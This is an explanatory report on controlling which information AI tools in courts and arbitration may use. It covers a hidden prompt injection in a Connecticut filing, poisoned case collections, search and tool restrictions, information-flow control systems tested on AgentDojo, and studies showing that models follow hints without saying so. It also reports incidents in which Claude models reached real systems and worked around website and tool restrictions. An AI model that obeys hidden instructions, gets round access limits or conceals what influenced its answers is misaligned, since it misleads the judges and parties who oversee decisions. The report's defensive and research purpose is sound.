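SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court document* (2026) describes what is believed to be the first documented attempt at prompt injection in a US court. A plaintiff representing himself in Connecticut hid an instruction in a motion, in white, 3-point text, telling any AI model reading it to agree with the filing. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* dates the motion to 24 July 2026. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space. The court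 did not use AI to review filings, so the text could not have worked there. The plaintiff called the hidden text an "audit" of the court's systems. Judge Walter Spader Jr. let the case continue but made him file on paper.

The judge objected that the other side could not see or answer the message. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that he compared it to an improper *ex parte* communication, in which one party contacts the judge without the other. Simply limiting software to what the parties file would not exclude hidden text, because the text is part of a filing.

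### Do the defences work?

404 Media gave the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. That is mildly reassuring, but it was one informal trial, and the motion wasn't also tested without the hidden text. We can't estimate a success rate from the known court cases either, because they came to light when a person or a program spotted the text, and a hidden instruction that worked might leave no sign.

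The CNJ guidance puts most weight on preparing documents before the model reads them. A separate program should record each passage's font size, colour, contrast and position, and use these to distinguish text a reader would see from text that looks hidden. It should keep the apparently hidden text out of the model's main context but preserve it with a note of where it came from, because a judge may need it as evidence of misconduct.

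Checks on the output are a weaker defence. A filter can stop a summarising tool from producing a phrase such as "I grant the request", which doesn't belong in a summary. But a summary can look neutral even when a hidden instruction has made the model omit the opponent's best point. The council also warns that human review can become a formality in busy courts unless reviewers can trace statements to their sources and see which passages the software flagged as suspicious. The council gives no success rates for these measures, and published tests on real court filings are hard to find.

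Removing hidden text leaves visible instructions in place. Parties file briefs to tell the court what to do, so "the tribunal should award $48,000" is both a command and a proper argument. A filter that removed every command would remove much of the advocacy. Software that tracks where text came from can stop a document from triggering an action, such as a web search, but it does not determine how persuasive the document should be.

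### A collection that someone has altered

Someone with access to an approved collection could add, change or delete documents. An added document has an effect only if the search retrieves it, so the person might fill it with words that a judge's question is likely to contain. The document could then distort any later case in which the search retrieves it, whereas a hidden instruction in a filing mainly affects one dispute.

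Yao and colleagues tested the effect of a badly corrupted collection. They stored 780 past cases, had a keyword search choose three for each request, and then reversed every recorded outcome. DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points towards the false outcomes, and still moved 15.6 points when the researchers removed near-copies of each request from the store. They detected no shift for Opus or Sol. Reversing every outcome is an extreme test, and a real intruder or a careless clerk would probably change far fewer. But a false outcome would have the same effect on the model whether someone entered it deliberately or by mistake.

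A court can restrict who may edit the collection and keep a log of changes. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each approved document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not an error already in the document when the court approved it. It also offers little protection when the collection is the case file, because the opposing parties supply it.

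### Why admission doesn't settle weight

A limit on sources is a yes-or-no test applied to each document before the model compares them. Evidence law similarly separates admissibility from weight. A judge who admits a surveyor's report has decided only that it may be considered. The judge must still decide how much weight to give it, and may find it thorough or barely credible.

With a model, that weight can depend on things the test doesn't cover. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, every request included the same rules, plus three past cases from the permitted set, but approvals ranged from 6.4% to 76.7% depending on the facts and outcomes of those cases. Two systems could likewise obey the limit by using only what is in the same builder's file, and still reach different decisions. One might allow the homeowner $9,000 for repairs because it gives more weight to the surveyor's evidence, and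 the other $2,000 because it gives more weight to the builder's lawyer's well-written argument.

To find out what changes the weight an AI system gives to permitted documents, a tester has to keep the documents the same and change how they are presented. The tribunal could run the case several times with the builder's submission first and several times with the homeowner's first. If the award depends on the order, the arbitrator should decide the amount without the system's draft.

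## How are limits enforced when a model can search and use tools?

A clerk who prepares a file controls what a model reads only if the model can't fetch anything else, and many legal tools can fetch more. While drafting the builder's award, a system with web search might look up the price of tiling. A system connected to the court's case-management software might open the email that the clerk removed. The limit therefore has to apply to the starting file and to every request the system makes.

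The model asks for a tool by writing text in a set format, such as the name of the search tool and a query (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Ordinary software reads the request, decides whether to run it and adds any result to the model's context. The more dependable limits apply when the software makes this decision, because it can refuse a request regardless of why the model made it.

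### From an instruction to a disconnected machine

The weakest control is an instruction in the prompt not to search. The search tool is still available, so if the model calls it anyway, the software will run the search. It is safer not to provide the tool. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Google's and Anthropic's models use their built-in web search only if the developer switches it on.

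If a court needs web search, the developer can restrict it to certain sites. A list of blocked sites keeps out known problems, such as a site with reviews of the builder, but the same reviews may appear on a site that nobody thought to block. A list of allowed sites is stronger because the software blocks every other site. Even so, a court that allows a newspaper's site for background also lets in the newspaper's report on the dispute.

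Either list has to cover every tool that can bring in text. Search results usually include a few lines from each page, so if the list applies only to opening pages, the model may still read the important sentence in the results. Murphy blocked certain addresses in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages.

A further restriction lets the model open only addresses that a search has already returned. This stops it from guessing an address, or following a link in a party's brief to a page that the party controls. But if the search covers the whole web, the model can still open any page the search finds.

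For a court's own files, the software can check each document's permissions first and search only the documents that the user may see in this case. This is safer than searching everything and removing forbidden results afterwards, because text that isn't searched can't end up in a snippet. Copies need the same restrictions as the originals, and so do summaries, such as an AI system's summary of the homeowner's settlement email.

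Permissions normally depend on who is asking. A judge's account can probably open most of the court's files, so a tool that runs under that account can open them too. The court could instead give the tool its own account, with access to one case at a time.

The strongest control is to run the model with no network access, so it can reach only the files supplied to it. A court that uses a commercial model can't disconnect it completely, because the model runs on the provider's computers. But the court can cut off the model's search and other tools.

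Someone also has to test that the internet connection is off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The affected runs were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It would be much easier for a court to try opening an outside page from the tool's machine before using the tool on a case.

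### When a model works around a restriction

A restriction can also fail because the model finds another way to the information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Often it had worked around a restriction, either on the website or in its own tools.

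Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four security incidents. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic thus removed the connection rather than relying on telling the model to behave differently.

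These cases don't show how often a legal research tool would do the same, but the builder's file illustrates the risk. Suppose the software blocks access to the settlement email. The model could then search for the amount in the builder's reply or in a letter about costs, and the software would allow both requests if nobody had restricted those documents. The software should therefore do more than return an error message. It could pause the task, record the blocked request, and wait for a clerk to decide whether the model may continue.

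### A date limit on web search

Sometimes a court wants a tool to search only pages from before a certain date. For example, Los Angeles tests its tool on motions that judges have already decided, and the tool would do misleadingly well if it found the rulings online. Researchers who test AI forecasters on past events have the same problem, and Murphy measured how well several controls solved it.

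His system predicted the answers to questions such as whether a share price would rise, using only information from before the date of the forecast. He set the search engine, Brave, to return only pages from before that date. But a page can keep its old date after someone updates it, so a model, Gemini 3 Flash, also read each result and dropped those that seemed to contain later information. Tools that supplied data such as share prices returned figures only up to that date. The software also blocked web addresses that might give away the answer, such as a question's own page on a prediction market. Any test of a system with web access needs a similar precaution, because the system may find the answer online instead of working it out.

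Murphy then had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, check 2,272 search results for later information:

| Grok's verdict | Results the filter kept | Results the filter dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Contains later information | 21 | 320 |
| Clean | 1,354 | 577 |

The search engine's date setting was a weak limit by itself, since Grok flagged 341 of the results, or 15%. Gemini's filter worked much better, leaving 21 flagged results among the 1,375 it kept, or 1.5%. But it also dropped 30% of the clean results, so a court using it might miss an important source.

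The 1.5% of results that were flagged affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%, because the system kept about 18 results for each question and any one of them could contain a leak. A court should therefore ask a vendor what share of cases had a leak, since the share of documents will look much smaller.

These figures are approximate because both models made mistakes and nobody checked all their verdicts by hand. Gemini dropped a page about the usual weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025. Grok flagged a report on Ethiopia because the page had a link with a later date in its title. Murphy did not measure whether the leaks changed any forecasts.

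### Labels that travel with the data

Site lists and document permissions control which documents a system can open, but they don't track how the information is used afterwards. The tribunal may be able to use the emailed settlement offer when deciding whether there was undue delay, but not when deciding the amount of the claim. The system therefore needs to read the email when it deals with delay and leave it out when it calculates the amount.

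Information-flow control is software that labels data by origin and blocks forbidden data from reaching a given step. Two prominent examples, both from 2025, are CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. Both mainly protect against prompt injection and leaks of confidential data, but a court could use similar software to enforce an input limit.

In FIDES, each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the software combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both:

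{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dora} = {Ben, Carl}

Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything the model was shown. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a set of rules. For example, it sends an email only if every recipient may read all the data that went into it, and makes a payment only if the decision to pay did not depend on untrusted text.

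This method could quickly stop the system from working, because everything the model writes after reading one untrusted email also counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name, such as "email 1", and showing the main model only the name. The main model can use a separate model, which has no tools, to read and summarise the email. The software stores the summary under another name, so the main model can include it in a message without reading it.

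CaMeL separates the two jobs more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted documents, and writes a plan as a short computer program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and extracts the values the plan needs. The software tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. An instruction hidden in a document can change one of these values, but it can't add a step to the plan.

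### Labelling the settlement offer

A tribunal could adapt these labels to record the issues on which it may use each item, instead of the people who may read it. The builder's file might then have these labels:

| Item | Issues on which the tribunal may use it |
|---|---|
| Surveyor's report | Amount, delay |
| Photograph attached to the email | Amount, delay |
| The $30,000 offer | Delay |
| A summary of all three | Delay |

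The summary is labeled like the one for Ben and Carl, so it keeps only "delay", the one issue that all three items share. When the system starts to work out the amount, the software withholds this summary and has a model write another from the report and the photograph. The step that deals with delay can still use the original summary. A single redacted file can't serve both steps, because it either contains the offer or leaves it out.

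But somebody has to attach the labels correctly, and Costa and colleagues assume that the labels already exist or that software can infer them. If the clerk overlooks the message that begins "As to your $30,000", the software will treat it as an ordinary email and pass it to every step.

The final award is another difficulty because it covers both issues. If the system combines its findings on delay and on the amount, the draft gets the label "delay" and the software blocks it. The tribunal would need a way to approve an exception, perhaps after the arbitrator has confirmed that the finding on delay doesn't mention the offer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proposes a programming language for AI systems in which each exception must be an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every place where the program relaxes a limit.

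The tribunal would also need the software to check what the model has read before letting it draft the award. FIDES normally checks labels just before a tool call and treats the model's answer to the user as harmless, but in arbitration that answer is the draft award. Costa and colleagues note that designers can move the check in this way. No such check can cover knowledge from training, because that knowledge has no labels.

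### What the checks cost

The standard test for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, travel, banking and messaging accounts. Researchers can plant instructions in the data to see whether the system follows them. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary tool-using system, both running GPT-4o. 152 of the planted instructions succeeded against the ordinary system without label checks, but none succeeded against either system with the checks on.

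The next table gives the share of tasks that each system completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | Ordinary system, no checks | Ordinary system, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost fewer tasks to the checks than the ordinary system did, except in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the stored names. A better model, the early reasoning model o1, had less trouble, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with it.

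Many of the remaining failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Several banking tasks require the system to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but the rules forbid payments that depend on untrusted text. A tribunal also has to act on what the parties have written. If its software used the banking rule and labelled every filing as untrusted, it would block every award. Labels based on issues would suit a tribunal better, but we can't tell from the AgentDojo results how many legal tasks such labels would block.

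Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. Without the label checks, it completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 37.5% with either model.

The checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished. But only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without them, so most of the protection came from writing the plan before anyone read the documents. That separation may be enough for a court worried only about hidden instructions. It would not keep the offer from affecting the amount, because a plan that includes "estimate the amount from the emails" would use the offer without any attack. To prevent that, the court would need the label checks and would have to accept that less work would be completed.

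Explicit exceptions may reduce the loss. Garby and colleagues built a system in their own language whose plans could include exceptions. With its checks always on, the system completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the system to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels correctly marked the file as untrusted, but the plan had made an exception for it.

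### How a label can get lost

Software that tracks labels can miss some of the ways information spreads. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes dropped the label when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text. They also found that CaMeL can miss information revealed when a program leaves a value unchanged. For example, a program might start by recording "the offer was large" as true, then change this to false if the offer is $25,000 or less. The homeowner offered $30,000, so the program never makes the change. CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes the value, so "the offer was large" stays unlabelled even though it reveals that the offer was over $25,000.

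FIDES has a similar limitation. It tracks data that passes directly from one step to another, but not what someone could infer from the AI system's choice of steps. If the AI system looks up the rules on settlement offers only when a file contains one, anyone who sees the search can infer that there was an offer.

FIDES can also allow short answers through. A rule may permit the main model to see a yes-or-no answer about a restricted document, because one word is very unlikely to contain a successful hidden instruction. Costa and colleagues did not use this option in their tests. It would be risky for a settlement offer, since "Did the homeowner offer to pay?" is a yes-or-no question. Several such answers would disclose even more. Each one can halve the range of possible amounts, so six are enough to place an offer of up to $48,000 within a range of $1,000:

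2⁶ = 64, which is more than the 48 ranges of $1,000

Sixteen answers would identify the offer to the dollar. A court that used this option would need to limit which questions the model could ask as well as the length of each answer.

### Passing information between agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Some systems divide the work between agents, so one might read the emails in the builder's case and another might draft the award. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used three agents that each ran CaMeL to show that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system.

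Researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent, which read the database, returned the applications along with a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. CaMeL correctly treated this material as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, whose job was to send notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user and sent the email.

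A settlement offer could get through in the same way. If the agent that reads the emails sends the drafting agent a plain-text summary, the drafting agent's software receives the text without the label "delay". Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached to the data. The software refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool.

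They tested this with five models and 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the new method. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

On a separate set of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping the labels attached between agents lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. A court that already uses CaMeL would therefore lose little performance by adding this protection, and the total loss should continue to fall if better models make fewer planning mistakes.

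### Connectors and memory

Many tools now get outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) warns that these two-way connections increase the risk of privacy and confidentiality breaches when they link tools across a court. A connector to the case-management system can also bring in information the court wants to exclude, such as the unredacted version of an email. The court can prevent this by limiting the connector to approved documents, or by disconnecting it while the system drafts the award.

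Because the connection works in both directions, the tool may also save its own work in the court's files. If it stores a case summary that mentions the $30,000, a later search could retrieve the summary even after the clerk has restricted the email. Each saved document therefore needs the labels of every source used to write it. A court without software that tracks labels could have the tool save its work in a folder that the tool doesn't search.

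Memory can carry information from one case to another. Some AI products keep notes from earlier conversations and add them to the context of new ones. If the builder was a party to another dispute last year, the context might include a note that the tribunal found him unreliable, even though neither side has mentioned that finding. The note would reach the model without any search, so a list of allowed sites would not stop it.

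Clearing the conversation removes earlier material from the model's context, and Garby and colleagues' language includes a command for this. Clearing doesn't delete notes that a product has stored elsewhere, so the court should also switch off memory. It should start a new session for each case and after any ruling that excludes evidence.

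## Can anyone check what a decision was based on?

Suppose the tribunal in the builder's case applied all these controls, and the homeowner still suspects that the $30,000 offer influenced the award. Checking that would mean answering three questions, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What could the system read? | A log of its inputs | Which inputs affected the answer |
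| What does the draft cite? | A support check | Reasons that the draft leaves out |
| What changes the answer? | A swap test | Whether one particular decision would have been different |

A system can pass the first two checks and still use information for the wrong purpose. Suppose the tribunal left the email in the file because it needed the offer to decide whether there was undue delay. The log would show that the model read only permitted documents, and the draft might cite the surveyor's report accurately for every defect and never mention the offer. But if a tester removed the offer and ran the file many more times, the average award might fall from $38,000 to $34,000, an effect that neither the log nor the citations would reveal.

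### What a log can show

A log is a record that ordinary software keeps while the system runs. To show what a decision was based on, it should include everything that entered the model's context, such as instructions, search results, notes from memory and the exact version of each document. It should also record the requests the software refused, the version of the model, and each draft with the changes a person made to it. Asking the model afterwards what it read can't replace the log, because the model can answer incorrectly.

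A list of permissions is much less useful than a log of the context for checking what a decision was based on. A tool connected to a case-management system might have permission to open 10,000 documents but open only six, and only the log would show which six.

Logs are most useful for establishing what a model did not read. If a complete log shows that the offer never entered the context in any form, the model can't have read it, though it may have guessed at it from other emails. The log can't show whether an offer that did enter the context made any difference. It also can't record the use of knowledge from training, because that knowledge never passes through the software as a document.

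### Does a model's reasoning reveal what it used?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show what influenced the answer. A model can choose an answer first and then produce steps that lead to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer was 4. They traced the model's internal calculations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, picking an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would produce 4. A model could arrive at a $7,000 allowance for the tiles in the same way, even if every figure in its explanation came from the surveyor's report.

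Researchers usually study this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. For one that resembled illegally obtained evidence, they told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, across the hints in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged those that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

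Those models are now old. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Each model acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of its cases. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the grading was more generous.

The models acknowledged hints from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, more than any other kind. They acknowledged a hint that they had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation least often, 35.5% of the time. So if a model's early assessment of a claim anchors its final draft, the model's reasoning may not show it.

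Young also searched for words that referred to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A judge who receives only the finished draft therefore sees the part less likely to mention the influence.

### Results for current models

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, while the GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely acknowledged it.

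All thirty models also disclosed hints more often when the hints led them to a wrong answer than when they led to a right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it fell to 19 when the researchers left out questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. This is awkward for courts because evidence law often excludes true information, and a model may be least likely to mention a forbidden fact when the fact is correct.

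These results are less certain for the newest commercial models, which show users only a summary of their reasoning. The grading is also uncertain, because Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts.

Emmons and colleagues made a more hopeful argument in 2025. If a model can use a piece of information only by doing a calculation too hard to do without writing it out, the calculation will appear where a person can see it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models. They used questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer either in plain view or behind a puzzle, such as an arithmetic problem.

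With the plain hint, GPT-5.5 chose the planted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With the puzzle, most models rarely followed the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed it, but almost always disclosed doing so. This fits Anthropic's view that the model's written reasoning is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". However, reasoning can predict what a model will do without including everything that influenced it.

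The settlement offer is more like the plain hint, because "$30,000" can influence a model without any calculation. If the clerk had removed the offer and the model had to work it out from several later emails, that work would be more likely to leave a visible trace.

How information reaches a model can also affect whether its reasoning shows that the information was used. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about someone's preferences, such as their political leanings. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to follow it in their reasoning if the information came from a tool than if the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would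 monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Preferences are not evidence, but legal AI systems often fetch documents through tools, so a court that relied on a model's reasoning could miss information that influenced the decision.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the three tools they gave it for describing the other model's activations improved its predictions. Anyone who can run the model is better off making the edit and checking whether the behaviour changes.

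### How to design a swap test

A swap test changes one detail of the input and checks whether the output changes. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 responses. The code named two of its values "max" and "min", although its results could go above "max". When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

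Thirty runs were enough because the effect was enormous. To detect a smaller change in how often one side wins, the number of decisions needed for each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power). For a change from 50% to 55%, the calculation is

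7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

so the tester needs about 1,560 decisions per version, or 3,120 in all. A change from 50% to 60% would take only about 385 per version.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the hidden biases it found were small, changing approval rates by two to five percentage points. When the study changed a sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other. A support check would probably have passed both explanations,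 because the debts were in the file.

The researchers needed fewer decisions because they compared two versions of the same application and counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If *b* pairs change in one direction and *c* in the other, McNemar's test calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 different building disputes through the system, each with and without a settlement offer. The offer changes 60 decisions in the builder's favour and 30 against him. The test statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, although the builders' win rate has risen by only 3 percentage points. With two unpaired groups, the tester would need about 4,350 decisions in each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53%.

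Amounts of money also need fewer runs, because each award carries more information than a yes or no. If awards on one file typically vary by $3,000 (their standard deviation) and the tester wants to detect a difference of $1,000, about 140 runs per version are enough:

2 × 7.84 × (3,000 / 1,000)² ≈ 141

However, running the builder's file 140 times measures the effect on that file only. An audit of the whole system needs many different files.

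The two versions must differ only in the item under test, which is hard to achieve. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check their edits for unintended changes, and it rejected 42% of the attributes they had planned to test. In the builder's case, deleting the offer would leave the reply that begins "As to your $30,000", and deleting both emails would make the file shorter. The tester could instead replace both with harmless emails of similar length.

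The test also needs a control, meaning a change that should make no difference, such as a new telephone number for the surveyor. Models sometimes react to trivial edits. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording of the prompt. If the new telephone number moves the award as much as removing the offer does, the system is unstable and the tester can't conclude that the offer matters. It also helps to make a change that should matter, such as doubling the surveyor's estimate, because if the award doesn't move, the test is not working.

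Testing many items increases the risk of false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% significance level by the number of items. For 20 items, the level falls to 0.25%, and the number of decisions needed per version rises from 1,560 to about 2,970.

A clean result doesn't guarantee that a model is unbiased either. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to be biased in particular ways, and the method detected 85% of these biases. It can also find a bias only if a person or a program has included it in the tests.

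### From a system to a single judgment

A court can use a swap test to judge whether to trust a system, but the test usually can't show a losing party why they lost. Suppose a settlement offer raises the builder's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. In 100 such cases, he would win 55 with the offer in the file and 50 without it. The offer must have decided at least 5 of those 55 wins, or 9%. But it could have decided as many as 50 if it also turned 45 would-be wins into losses, because the totals would be the same.

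To prove from the win rates alone that the offer more likely than not decided a particular win, a party must show that the offer more than doubled the chance of winning. A very large effect can meet this standard. In the computer code example, the names must have caused at least 25 of the 26 mistakes. An influence of a few percentage points would be serious across thousands of cases but would not meet the standard in any one of them.

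Even a very large effect is evidence only about the draft. An arbitrator who signs the draft may have reached the same figure independently or accepted it without much thought, and nobody can repeat the arbitrator's decision with the offer removed.

The losing party also has to be able to run the test. That requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same documents, all of which the court or its vendor controls. If the vendor has since replaced the model, even the court may not be able to repeat the decision.

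### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

In practice, parties have had to rely on the text of the decision. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, brought an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam. He argued that Valve's monopoly had raised prices. An AAA arbitrator ruled for Valve in January 2025, and LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside.

LaPaglia's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025) gives three grounds, one of which is that the arbitrator handed over his role to AI. LaPaglia pointed to statements in the award that had no citations and, he said, no basis in the record. One was that the game platform Roblox was succeeding with "more mature content like horror elements", which he said was also untrue. The award also mentioned a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition for the Chinese market.

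If LaPaglia is right about the record, these are examples of information from outside it. They don't show where the information came from, because the arbitrator could have read about the games industry himself. LaPaglia's evidence of AI use was thin. He said that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article, was about to leave on a trip, and had issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph and was told that the writing suggested AI. ChatGPT can't look up who wrote a paragraph, so its answer is very weak evidence. Valve treated that answer as LaPaglia's only purported evidence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*.

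The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000, the threshold for federal jurisdiction. It did not rule on the question of AI.

LaPaglia might have struggled to overturn the award anyway, because US courts can do so only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor, doubted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that a single invented citation would be enough. But if the Roblox statement wasn't in the record, LaPaglia had no chance to answer it, and that objection applies whether or not AI supplied the statement.

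### The Quebec annulment

It is easier to prove that a decision cited invented legal authorities, because anyone can look them up. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because it cited invented authorities (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, 2026). A company that provided housing for adults in care had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the company missed a deadline in its contract.

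The arbitrator cited five authorities to support his own reasoning: an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. None of them existed, and the reference numbers for the court decisions led to other cases.

The health body argued that the judge could not find that the arbitrator had used AI without expert evidence. The judge disagreed, because a civil court needs only to find that something is more likely than not. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The false authorities were central to the award's reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The judge therefore found that the failure had probably affected the outcome significantly, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

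He also said that an award would not necessarily be overturned just because it contained a wrong citation or the arbitrator had used AI to help write it, and that the result might differ if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports that the arbitrator later gave a different account. He said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he was careless, but the AI did not decide the case. The text of the award can't show whether his account is true, because false citations look the same whether the tool added them before or after he reached his conclusion. A log and a dated earlier draft could have helped, and Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use AI.

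The case is therefore only limited comfort to a party worried about outside facts. A simple search exposed the false citations, but it would not expose a realistic tiling price that came from the model's training data, especially if that price affected the allowance without appearing in the award.

Influence on the outcome also matters in other legal systems, according to Mayer Brown. In England, a party must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. In France, a court could annul an award if the tribunal relied on decisive AI-generated evidence that the parties had no chance to debate. The English standard of "might well" is easier to meet than "more likely than not", so a moderate swap test result could help a party there if it had access to the system.

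### What the parties are told

A party can't ask for the log of a tool they don't know about. The Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only for documents written entirely by generative AI, whereas an input limit concerns what information reached the judge. A judge who read an AI memo containing a fact from outside the record, then wrote the ruling personally, would have nothing to disclose. A routine order that a tool wrote entirely from the record would need a disclosure, even though it might involve no outside information.

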